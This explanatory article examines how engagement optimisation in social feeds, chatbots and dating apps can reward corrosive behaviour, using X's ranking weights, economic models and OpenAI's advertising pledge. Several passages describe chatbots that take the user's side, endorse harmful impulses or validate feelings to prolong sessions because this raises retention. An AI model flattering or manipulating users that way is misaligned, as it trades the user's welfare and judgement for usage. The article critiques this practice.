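# Engagement optimisation in consumer apps and why it can reward socially corrosive behaviour

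## How an app is optimised for engagement

Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing an app's content, replies or design features because they increase its measured use. Social networks do it when they rank posts, dating apps when they pick which profiles to show, and chatbot companies when they decide how their chatbots respond. Critics argue that the practice can favour behaviour that harms people, such as insulting political opponents or, in a chatbot, agreeing with a user's harmful impulses, even if nobody at the company intends this.

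Amazon deployed the first widely known large-scale recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social networks adopted recommenders only in the 2010s. Engineers largely set Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, by hand, deciding, for instance, how much more a photo should count than a line of text. Twitter (now X) had no ranked feed until 2016. Machine learning then replaced most of the hand-set rules, and TikTok built its whole product on recommendation. *The Missing Link* (2026) puts the share of content that comes from friends or followed accounts at 7% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook, so software now picks most of what people see on both services.

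### The basic terms

Engagement means measured use of an app, such as clicks, replies, minutes spent and days returned. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end and types a question under it has engaged twice. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. If 1,000 people install a language course on 1 March and 300 of them open it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 30%.

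Companies use both numbers as proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what they want, much as a teacher might count pages read to gauge understanding. A company may want revenue or contented users, but its software can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because people respond to each post in the feed, or don't, immediately. But proxies go wrong in familiar ways. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and Narayanan blames that measure for the clickbait thumbnails that spread across the site. YouTube then switched to predicted watch time.

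A person's clicks and minutes show their revealed preference, meaning what their actions suggest they want. Their stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The two can differ, as when someone says they want to be asleep by eleven but scrolls until one. Apps hold far more data on what people do than on what they say they want. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more watches to learn from.

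Users' actions are also ambiguous signs of what they want to see. Young people who took part in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026) described engaging with material out of concern, to disagree or to support somebody, and then getting more of the same. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that such errors would not average out. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, so a model trained on behaviour learns the reactions best. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate the size of the effect.

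An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. A weather app might send half its users a morning alert and count how many in each half open the app that day.

Corrosive behaviour is behaviour by an app or its users that harms other people or damages a user's judgement, a user's relationships or shared norms. Examples include a chatbot that hears one side of a family quarrel and urges the user to cut off their sister, and a commenter who mocks a stranger's accent for laughs.

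### How a feed ranks posts

X is the best-documented case, because it has published large parts of its code several times since 2023. The "For You" feed, its main page of recommended posts, works roughly like this:

1. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at about 1,700 in the 2025 release. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and blocked accounts.
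2. A model predicts, for each post, the probability of every action this user might take. X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in the notes to its code. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, and also tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.
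4. It sorts the posts by score, after marking down repeated posts by one author, and shows the top of the list.
5. It records what the user does. Those records feed later predictions and become training data for the next version of the model.

The third step comes down to one line:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The predicted probability of a reaction is a forecast, which can be right or wrong, while the weight it is multiplied by is the platform's judgement of what that reaction is worth (Li and Gao, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026) gives the weight of a like as still 0.5, so the ratio had fallen to ten to one.

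Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. Outsiders can read the form of the calculation with some confidence, but they cannot rerun it.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed has two posts to place. Post A is a friend's calm note about their week, and Post B insults a rival political group. The engagement rates in this example are invented and higher than is typical. According to Narayanan, a user on most platforms engages with under 1% of recommended posts.

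| | Like | Comment | Share | Score, likes only | Score, weights 1, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (calm note) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Post B (insult) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

If the company counts only likes, the friend's note (A) scores higher than the insult (B). If it counts a comment or a share as ten likes, the insult wins easily, with 0.40 of its 0.66 coming from comments. The insult also scores higher when every action has a weight of 1, but only slightly, at 0.12 to 0.115. With X's 2023 weights, the insult would score 0.59 and the note 0.19.

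An app can promote hostility without its engineers intending it. They made a reasonable-sounding guess that people who comment care more than people who tap a heart (Facebook gave comments and reshares extra weight in 2018), but the formula has no term for insults. Narayanan gives the example of web advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Very few people click on any advertisement, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on a disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the system counts it as a success. It doesn't record the people who recoiled. People who post then adapt to what spreads. Narayanan cites research on American politicians who became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention.

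The closest real counterpart to Post B comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, asked them about their values, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. The posts people liked tended to express values they held, with an average correlation of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. For posts they replied to, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.06 respectively. The values the feed promoted correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15 overall. This is consistent with people replying to argue and the feed then showing them more to argue with. But the study is observational, and its evidence on replies is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement events, which suggests roughly 65 replies in the labelled sample of 961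 events from 149 people.

Li and Gao interpret replies differently, as a more thoughtful response, because a reply takes more effort than a tap. They studied posts on X about the 2024 US election. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources, and 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility sources. When they halved the reply weight in a simulation of X's ranking, exposure shifted slightly towards the low-credibility posts. Both findings can be true, since a heavy weight on replies may reduce the reach of low-credibility links while increasing the reach of provocative posts. A claim that "engagement" rewards bad behaviour therefore has to specify which type of engagement and which behaviour it means.

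Negative weights complicate the example further. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a reading by the user Mick of the code X released in December, a predicted "not interested" now lowers a post's score as much as 78.7 likes would raise it. If one viewer in a hundred would tap it on Post B and nobody would on Post A, B loses 0.79 and drops to the bottom. This protects viewers who dislike the insult but has no effect for viewers who enjoy it.

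### The same selection by A/B test

Apps without a feed can also be optimised for engagement. For example, a company might test two versions of a chatbot on 100,000 users each. When a user complains about a friend, one version suggests that the friend may have a point and the other takes the user's side. If 40% of the first group and 42% of the second are still using the app after 30 days, the company ships the version that takes the user's side. Its staff choose by comparing the two percentages and may never read the conversations. A company can also train a chatbot to favour replies that keep people using the app, through a reward model that scores replies.

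Companies test notification designs in the same way, and the result can depend on how long the test runs. Narayanan reports that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. If the company had stopped the test after a week, it would have kept a design that reduced engagement in the long term. Long tests are rare because companies make many other changes in the meantime and usually will not wait.

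Somebody normally approves the winner of an A/B test and could ask why it won, whereas feed-ranking software places each post without anyone checking. This difference matters when judging who is responsible for the outcome.

### Which harms the numbers can miss

A/B tests can detect harm to an app's users more easily than harm to other people. If an app makes users miserable, they may eventually leave, and a long enough test can detect that. But someone who spreads false stories about an election may love the app while harming people who never open it. Narayanan says A/B tests cannot measure such collective harm even in theory. The method assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but damage to a democracy affects the treatment and control groups alike. His claim is slightly too strong, since a company could randomise whole cities instead of individuals and detect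 some of the spillover, though national politics would still affect every city in the test.

Time spent on an app is also a poor measure of harm. A migrant who spends three hours a day on video calls with family may be better off for it. Ten minutes with a chatbot that endorses a cruel message to an ex-partner can do lasting damage while adding little to the usage figures. Evidence that an app increases time spent therefore does not show that it causes harm, which has to be measured separately.

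### The five-step argument

The case against engagement optimisation is a chain of five claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *Apps select for engagement.* Published code, companies' reports on how they train their models, and internal documents can test this directly. X is unusual in publishing so much, so for most other apps the evidence comes from leaks, court cases and voluntary disclosure.
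2. *Corrosive behaviour raises engagement.* Records of what people click on and reply to can show a correlation. To show a cause, someone has to vary the hostility or the flattery and watch what users do. Each behaviour needs its own test, because a result about insults implies little about dating apps.
3. *Selection therefore increases corrosive behaviour.* This looks like simple logic, but filters and negative weights can cancel the effect. Mathematical models can work out the conditions under which it holds, and field experiments that compare an engagement-ranked feed with another feed can check whether it does.
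4. *Harm follows.* A feed with more insults in it has not yet hurt anyone. Experiments that measure users' attitudes, judgement or relationships can detect harm, at least over the days or weeks they last. Observation of deployed chatbots can show that damaging conversations occur, but has trouble showing that engagement optimisation caused them.
5. *Company incentives do not correct it.* Economic models can say when a firm would profit from fixing the problem. Internal records show what managers did once they knew.

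Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by Epstein and colleagues in a post that 404 Media quoted in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait" (content made to provoke anger) "was the reply predictor." X had then multiplied the value of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, favouring posts predicted to get replies spread hostile content, and X acted to reduce it. In the quoted post, he gives no figure for the change's effect on usage, so it is weak evidence on whether X would accept a loss of engagement to reduce ragebait.

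## Mathematical models of engagement and user welfare

Choosing whatever gets the most engagement can leave users better or worse off, depending on why some options get more engagement than others. A simple selection model shows how. Suppose a company is choosing between several versions of an app. Each version's engagement, E, is the sum of V, which benefits the user, and X, a pull that harms the user:

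E = V + X

A video that teaches someone to fix a dripping tap has a high V, while an insult that the user can't resist answering has a high X. The user's welfare is V − X. Across versions, V and X are independent normal (bell-curve) variables with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. These numbers are invented. The company can only measure engagement, E, so it ships the version with the highest E.

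When two independent normal variables with a mean of zero add up to a known total, the expected value of each is the total multiplied by that variable's share of the variance. V has a variance of 1 and X has a variance of 4, so their expected values are E/5 and 4E/5. Expected welfare is E/5 − 4E/5, or −0.6E, so the more engaging a version is, the worse off its users are likely to be.

The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is on average 2.51 above it. The standard deviation of E is √5, or about 2.24. The first two rows of the table follow from these figures, and the last two use the same calculation with a standard deviation of 0.5 for X.

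| Standard deviation of X | Versions compared | Winner's engagement | Benefit (V) | Harmful pull (X) | Welfare (V − X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −3.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | +1.7 |

Engagement is a good proxy for welfare when benefit varies more between versions than harmful pull does. Pull that is equally strong in every version has no effect on which one is chosen, however much harm it does. Testing more versions magnifies the proxy's effect on welfare, so a company with a bad proxy does more damage by testing 100 versions than by testing 10. Even with a bad proxy, the chosen version has above-average benefit (1.1 in the second row), so the company could truthfully say that it benefits users.

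The sign of the result doesn't depend on V and X being independent, because the covariance of V + X with V − X is the variance of V minus the variance of X, whatever the correlation between them. The result does depend on how much harm a unit of pull does. If each unit reduced the user's welfare by k units instead of one, selection with the larger spread would hurt users only if k were above a quarter. Nobody has measured these spreads for a real app, so the model shows what to look for but not whether a given app is in the top or bottom half of the table.

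It also gives users no way to leave and no account of why anyone would keep using something that harms them.

### Staying longer than one wants to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it out of kindness, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been the right thing to do if it had held salad.

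They model the user as two selves. An impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. A reflective one, "system 2", thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only its preferences as the user's real ones. A session goes like this:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, knowing roughly how the session will go.
2. After each item, there is a probability p that the item appealed to system 1. If it did, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
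3. If it didn't, system 2 gets to choose, and it leaves if it has had enough. After each item the probability that it still wants more is q.

While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After that, items are worth nothing. Throughout, each item uses up time worth W, which the user could have spent on something else. If the user opens the app, two formulas follow:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

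expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the left-hand term covers the part of the session that system 2 wanted, and the right-hand term covers the overrun. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. As an example, let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that system 2 wants ten videos on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to the user |
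|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Longer use means lower welfare here because every extra video is one the user didn't want. At p = 0.85 the harm from the overrun would exceed the benefit of the wanted videos, so system 2 would stop opening the app. If a company raised p step by step, usage would climb and then collapse, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

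Suppose the company had improved its videos instead, so that system 2 wanted 14 of them and p stayed at 0. The session would again be 14 videos long, so the company couldn't tell the two cases apart from session length alone, but the net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

Most real changes would affect several of these quantities at once. If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, some moreishness can be good for people. In the example, if v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, before starting to fall. Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when system 1 plays no part, because less valuable content may take longer to satisfy the user. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising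 benefit if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The selection model has a looser condition, requiring only that pull vary less than value.

A company could find out which case it is in by surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also count how many people come back as well as how long they stay, because moreish content lengthens sessions while driving some people away. Or it could insert a suggested break, which would barely affect people who still want to watch but would lead those watching only on impulse to stop.

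The assumption I'd most want to relax is that system 2 foresees its own lapses.

 

Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that people correctly predict how much they will use an app and open it only if they expect to benefit. Nobody in the model therefore ends up worse off on average than if they had never opened the app, so it explains wasted time better than lasting harm. People could lose overall if they underestimate how long they will scroll, or if they feel they have to be on an app because their friends are. The model also leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues say may play a major role in overuse.

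### Steering the algorithm by refusing

A user who understands all this might try to retrain the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what that takes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. Users commit to a pattern of accepting and refusing recommendations, and the algorithm responds to that pattern to maximise engagement.

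One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer keeps this person listening for 40 minutes and calm music for 10 (the figures here and below are invented). An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless the user refuses more than three times in four. With each refusal, the user gives up music that still has some value to them.

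How hard this is depends on everybody else. If enough listeners want calm music, the algorithm offers it from the start, and their readiness to refuse the singer costs them nothing. If most listeners really do want the singer, the user has to reject the singer outright to stand out from them. Suppose a session with the singer is worth 8 to the user and a calm one is worth 10. Accepting the singer every time brings 8 per recommendation. Refusing once brings 0 now and 10 every time afterwards. If the user values each step at a fraction γ of the one before, refusing pays when 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali converts γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so this user has to look more than five recommendations ahead. In general:

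required horizon = value of the better content / (value of the better content − value of the tempting content)

Users with a shorter horizon give in and get the tempting content indefinitely. If the singer's music were worth 9.5, the required horizon would be 20 steps. But a user would then lose only 0.5 per step by giving in, so the required horizon can be long even when the loss per step is small.

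Shirali then adds a button, like X's "not interested" option, that is slightly annoying to press and tells the algorithm that the user isn't interested. If pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, the required horizon in the example with values of 8 and 10 falls from 5 steps to 4.25. If the singer held the user for only 12.5 minutes instead of 40, it would fall to about 2, so the button helps less when the temptation is stronger.

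Shirali makes the demanding assumptions that people know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. The young people mentioned earlier, however, sent unintended signals when they engaged with posts out of concern or disagreement. The model may suit chatbots better in one respect, since people often open them deliberately. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot, where the user decides to start a session but impulse determines when it ends. The chatbot prolongs conversations by validating the user's feelings, even if this delays meaningful progress.

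### Content that lowers enjoyment but raises time spent

Harmful content can keep people on an app even if they have perfect self-control. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show this with a user who always chooses the amount of time that suits them best, given the share of harmful content, h, set by the platform. A higher h lowers the user's overall enjoyment, but it can increase the time they spend if it makes each additional minute more valuable. Economists call harmful content a complement to time when it has this effect.

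The distinction between total enjoyment and the value of one more minute is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose someone who spends q hours a week on an app gets this net benefit, after subtracting the value of their time:

net benefit = (2 + h)q − q²/2 − 3h

The last term, 3h, is the damage that harmful content does however long the person stays, such as the hurt of seeing an insult aimed at people like them. The h in the bracket is the extra interest that harmful content adds to every hour, because the person wants to see how the argument turns out. The best choice is 2 hours with no harmful content, for a net benefit of 2, and 3 hours with only harmful content, for a net benefit of 1.5. The person spends 50% more time on the app and gets 25% less benefit from it, even though they choose the best number of hours in both cases.

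This result depends on the assumption that toxic content and time on the app are complements. If insults made people want to close the app, the same calculation would give shorter visits. Some evidence supports this assumption. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in Integrity Institute's *Social Media and the Spread of Harmful Content*). Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts from people in an experiment, and those people spent less time on the sites (*Toxic content and user engagement on social media*).

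Users can still leave, which limits how far a platform will go. Each increase in h makes those who stay spend longer but pushes some people's net benefit below zero, and total engagement falls once the departures outweigh the extra hours. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a platform funded by advertising may find it profitable to put harmful posts in feeds and also to remove some of them publicly, if users like to see rule-breakers punished. Evidence that a company deletes a lot of abuse is therefore compatible with its ranking software promoting abuse. (Subscriptions remove the incentive to show harmful content, except where users value other people's activity enough.)

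The model works less well if users can control h themselves. The user in the example would be better off with no harmful content and would mute it if muting were easy and reliable.

### How users with extreme views shape everyone's ranking

The models discussed so far cover harm to the person using the app, while *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models harm that passes from some users to others through the ranking.

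In one model, users want to know the truth about something, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a private impression. These impressions and the available news items both form bell curves centred on the truth. A user can see which side an item is on before clicking, but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer items from their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top.

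After clicking on an item, a user may "highlight" it by liking or sharing it. Germano and colleagues assume that people only highlight items close to their own view, and that people with more extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version of their formula, someone exactly in the middle never highlights anything. The probability that a person is willing to highlight is 39% at one standard deviation from the middle and 86% at two.

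The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity and a highlight adds a further η (the Greek letter eta). This creates a feedback loop: users with extreme views highlight extreme items, those items rise, more people click on them, and some of those people highlight them in turn. After many rounds, clicks settle into a stable pattern:

clicks on items at position y ∝ (1 + η × highlights expected per click at y) × supply of items at y

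If η is 0, clicks follow the supply of items and cluster around the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow the highlights, which form two humps, one on each side of the truth. Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η raises engagement, misinformation (the average distance between the truth and what people click on) and polarisation (the gap between what the two sides click on). In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. This happens even though nobody in the model wants to mislead anyone and the supply of news never changes.

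The result reverses if people in the middle are as willing to highlight as everyone else. Most people are near the middle, so highlights then favour accurate items, and raising η to 100 cuts misinformation to 1.7 and polarisation to 1.3. Data must settle which case applies, and Germano and colleagues point to data from over 10 million American Facebook users, which Bakshy and colleagues published in 2015. People with strong political leanings did a disproportionate amount of the sharing for political news, but not for sport or entertainment. A heavy weight on shares could therefore improve a feed of restaurant reviews but damage one of political news.

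I would call the placing of the truth in the middle of opinion the weakest assumption.

 

The model by Germano and colleagues treats extreme items as inaccurate by definition, but where most people are wrong about something, a ranking that favours the middle would favour their error. The researchers acknowledge that their results may change when the truth lies far from the dividing line between the two sides. Their model covers what people click on but leaves out how clicking changes people's beliefs.

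Facebook's decision in January 2018 to give more weight to shares, comments and reactions, which amounts to raising η, allowed a test of the prediction. The Italian test compared survey answers from the months before and after the change, among people who did and didn't use the internet to form political opinions. Among those who did, the share who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to those who didn't, from an overall base of 36%. The US test compared Facebook users with users of other social media between 2016 and 2019. The share calling themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative" rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users, from a base of 19%, though one of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

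Germano and colleagues also used the Italian surveys to measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It rose by 0.067 more among internet users, which is about 0.12 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of 0.57 in their table. They mistakenly describe it as around 0.9 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect.

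These modest effects are consistent with the model but don't prove it. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so internet use served as a proxy. Its definition of "non-moderate" includes anyone who answered plain "left" or "right". Italy also held a general election in March 2018, although the estimates get larger, if anything, when Germano and colleagues drop the months before the vote. The American surveys are too irregular to show reliably whether the groups were already diverging. Experiments in 2020 that altered what people saw in their Facebook feeds for three months did not significantly change their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short and that changing a few people's feeds misses the effects of changing everyone's. Their Italian data give some support to the first point, since the rise in non-moderate answers became statistically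 significant only in the third month after the update.

### The objection that people should decide for themselves

Many people's first reaction to this literature is that users click voluntarily. On this view, if someone watches 14 videos, an economist who says they really wanted only ten is substituting their own judgement for the user's.

The objection is strongest against Kleinberg and colleagues and Shirali, who assume that the reflective self is the real one. Reflective answers have their own distortions. For example, a person may say they want less celebrity gossip because it sounds better, and then enjoy reading it. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, put the share of social media users with self-control problems at up to 60%. A compulsory time limit would restrict the other 40% or more for the sake of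 those users.

A company that ranks by clicks takes the side of users' impulsive selves. Tools that people choose for themselves avoid much of the difficulty of deciding which side to take. If users can add break reminders to their own feeds, those who like long sessions can ignore the option. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies track how many people add reminders. If that number grows as engagement rises, the extra engagement is probably unwanted.

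The objection has little force against the model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, because users in it are worse off by their own standards and never chose the share of harmful content.

It also misses most of what Germano and colleagues describe, because one person's shares change what other people see. They propose taxing platforms for each highlight, much as governments tax polluters, and deny that this would be a paternalistic "sin tax" on users. Their proposal still needs a value judgement, which can't be derived from the mathematics, about how much engagement is worth giving up for less misinformation and polarisation. They represent this judgement by a weight from 0 to 1. The best η is as high as possible when almost all the weight is on engagement, and close to zero when almost all of it is on misinformation and polarisation.

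## Economic models of the incentive, tested on dating apps

The models described so far treat engagement as the company's goal. Most companies want revenue, and how closely revenue follows engagement depends on what they charge for.

Advertising ties revenue most closely to time spent in the app. Suppose a video app shows an ad every three minutes and earns one cent per ad. Someone who watches for 30 minutes a day brings in 10 cents, and someone who watches for an hour brings in 20. An extra minute is worth the same to the company whether or not the viewer is glad to have spent it watching.

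A subscriber pays the same for two hours a month as for sixty, so long sessions earn the company nothing extra. For a chatbot they cost money, because every reply uses computing power. But the company still needs subscribers to stay, which is harmless if they do so because the product is good, and less so if it hasn't yet solved the problem they came with.

In-app purchases can charge people directly for using an app, often after the company has limited free use. Tinder, a dating app whose users swipe right on a profile to show interest, has limited people to 100 free swipes a day and sold them more, according to the business technology site Verdict. Verdict cites a study from Queen Mary University of London that put the match rate at 10.5% for women and 0.6% for men. At 0.6%, a man who uses all his free swipes every day gets about four matches a week, which makes him more likely to buy extra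 swipes than someone who matches within the first few.

This revenue doesn't reflect harm to people who don't use the app. If a video mocking a shopkeeper gets two million views, the company earns advertising income while the shopkeeper loses customers. Economists call such a cost an externality. It affects the company's finances only if users or advertisers leave because of it, or if a court or regulator makes the company pay.

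### OpenAI's promise about time spent

In January 2026, shortly before the first ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, in which it pledged, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that ads would not influence answers. Chief executive Sam Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

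OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, after the Cyber Monday sales, finance chief Sarah Friar said annualised ad revenue had reached $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). That figure probably overstates typical revenue because it was measured around a shopping peak. The company's goal for 2030 is $100 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

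OpenAI said in August that its January principles still guided the ad business. But the pledge on time covers only part of the incentive. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, they can pay by the view or by the click, and OpenAI planned to put its first ads at the bottom of answers. Someone who asks ten questions therefore creates more room for ads than someone who asks three, regardless of how long each person spends. OpenAI could keep its pledge on time and still favour a version of ChatGPT that brings people back more often, which would also help its subscription income.

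EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects the ads and another writes the replies. This separation should help stop a hotel chain from paying to appear in travel advice, but it doesn't affect whether the replies encourage people to keep talking. Usage figures wouldn't reveal a broken promise either, because they also rise when a product improves, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

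### What a dating app earns from a bad match

Dating apps are the sharpest case, because a successful match removes two customers at once. Suppose an app charges $20 a month. Each month a share m of its subscribers leave because they have found a partner, and a share d leave because they are fed up. The average subscriber then stays for 1/(m + d) months, so:

revenue per subscriber = 20/(m + d)

Some happy couples also recommend the app. If each subscriber who finds a partner brings in half a new subscriber on average, and the newcomers behave in the same way, the formula becomes:

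revenue per subscriber, including referrals = 20/(m + d − 0.5m)

All the figures in the table are invented.

| | m | d | Leave with a partner | Revenue | Revenue with referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good matching | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | $133 | $200 |
| Worse matching, patient users | 0.05 | 0.08 | 38% | $154 | $190 |
| Worse matching, impatient users | 0.05 | 0.12 | 29% | $118 | $138 |

Without referrals, worse matching is more profitable if the successful exits it prevents outnumber the frustrated exits it adds. In the second row, it prevents five successful exits per 100 subscribers a month and adds three frustrated ones, so the company gains $21 per subscriber. With impatient users, it adds seven frustrated exits and the company loses money. Referrals favour good matching, which becomes the more profitable of the first two rows once each matched subscriber brings in more than 0.4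 new ones.

A company that relied on A/B tests could choose the less profitable matching even if it cared only about money. A test would show $133 for the good matching and $154 for the worse, but it would miss the effect of referrals, because the friends of happy couples would be assigned to either version at random. The company would then ship the worse matching and earn $190 per subscriber instead of $200, without anyone having decided to keep people single.

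### A matchmaker that gains from mismatching

The revenue formula takes m and d as given. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, works out how a profit-maximising company would choose its matches when users know what it is doing and respond sensibly. The company has no competitors and knows exactly how desirable each user is. Everyone agrees on who is desirable. Each round goes like this:

1. New users join those who haven't yet found a partner.
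2. A fixed share of users, δ, drop out, perhaps because they met someone offline.
3. Everyone else bears a cost s, which is either a fee or the nuisance of watching ads.
4. The company shows each user one person from the other side of the market.
5. If both accept, they leave as a couple, and each gets a benefit equal to their two desirability scores multiplied together. If either refuses, both go back to searching.

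Users accept anyone who is worth more to them than searching on. If someone who drops out gets nothing, the value of searching on is:

value of searching = (1 − δ) × (chance of a match this round × its benefit − s) / chance of leaving this round

The model describes a steady state, in which as many people join each round as leave. The number of users of each type is therefore the number joining per round divided by each user's chance of leaving that round, so halving that chance doubles the number of paying users. The company lengthens searches by showing people partners they will refuse or who will refuse them. It can do this only while less sought-after users still get enough out of the app to join, and more sought-after users are still hopeful enough to hold out for each other.

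In an example with invented numbers, half the newcomers have a desirability score of 2 and half a score of 1. One user in six drops out each round, and the company can't charge more than 0.4 a round. The company could pair 2s with 2s and 1s with 1s immediately, but its best policy is to show each user someone of their own type only 40% of the time.

| | Like with like | Mismatching |
|---|---|---|
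| Average rounds on the app | 1 | 2 |
| Users who find a partner | 83% | 67% |
| Company's revenue per user | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Net benefit to a user with score 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Net benefit to a user with score 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At 40%, continuing to search is worth exactly 2 to a user with a score of 2, the same as settling for a 1. If the company showed them fewer 2s, they would start settling for 1s. A user with a score of 1 has a 40% chance per round of a match worth 1, which just covers the cost of 0.4. Revenue doubles, but users lose more than twice what the company gains, because some people who would have found a partner drop out.

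A company with no data on its users would have to pair them at random. In the example, users would then meet their own type half the time, and revenue would be 0.57 per user. This company uses its data to match people worse than chance would, and makes more money as a result.

Mismatching is the more profitable strategy only under certain conditions, mainly that the company has limited pricing power. If it could charge each user the full value of their best match, 4 for a 2 and 1 for a 1, it would pair like with like in the first round and earn 2.08 per user, about three times as much as by mismatching at 0.4. But few people would pay an app thousands of dollars before a first date, and Gieselmann points out that Apple caps in-app purchases at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge over ten times that.

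A company that must charge everyone the same fee has another reason to mismatch users. In the example, a 1 who meets only other 1s won't pay more than 1 per round, and a fee of 1 brings in 0.83 per user. If the company pairs a fifth of each type with the other type, the app becomes more valuable to the 1s, so the fee can rise to 1.2 and revenue to 1.00 per user. Some people then leave with a partner who suits them less well, although the company doesn't prolong anyone's search.

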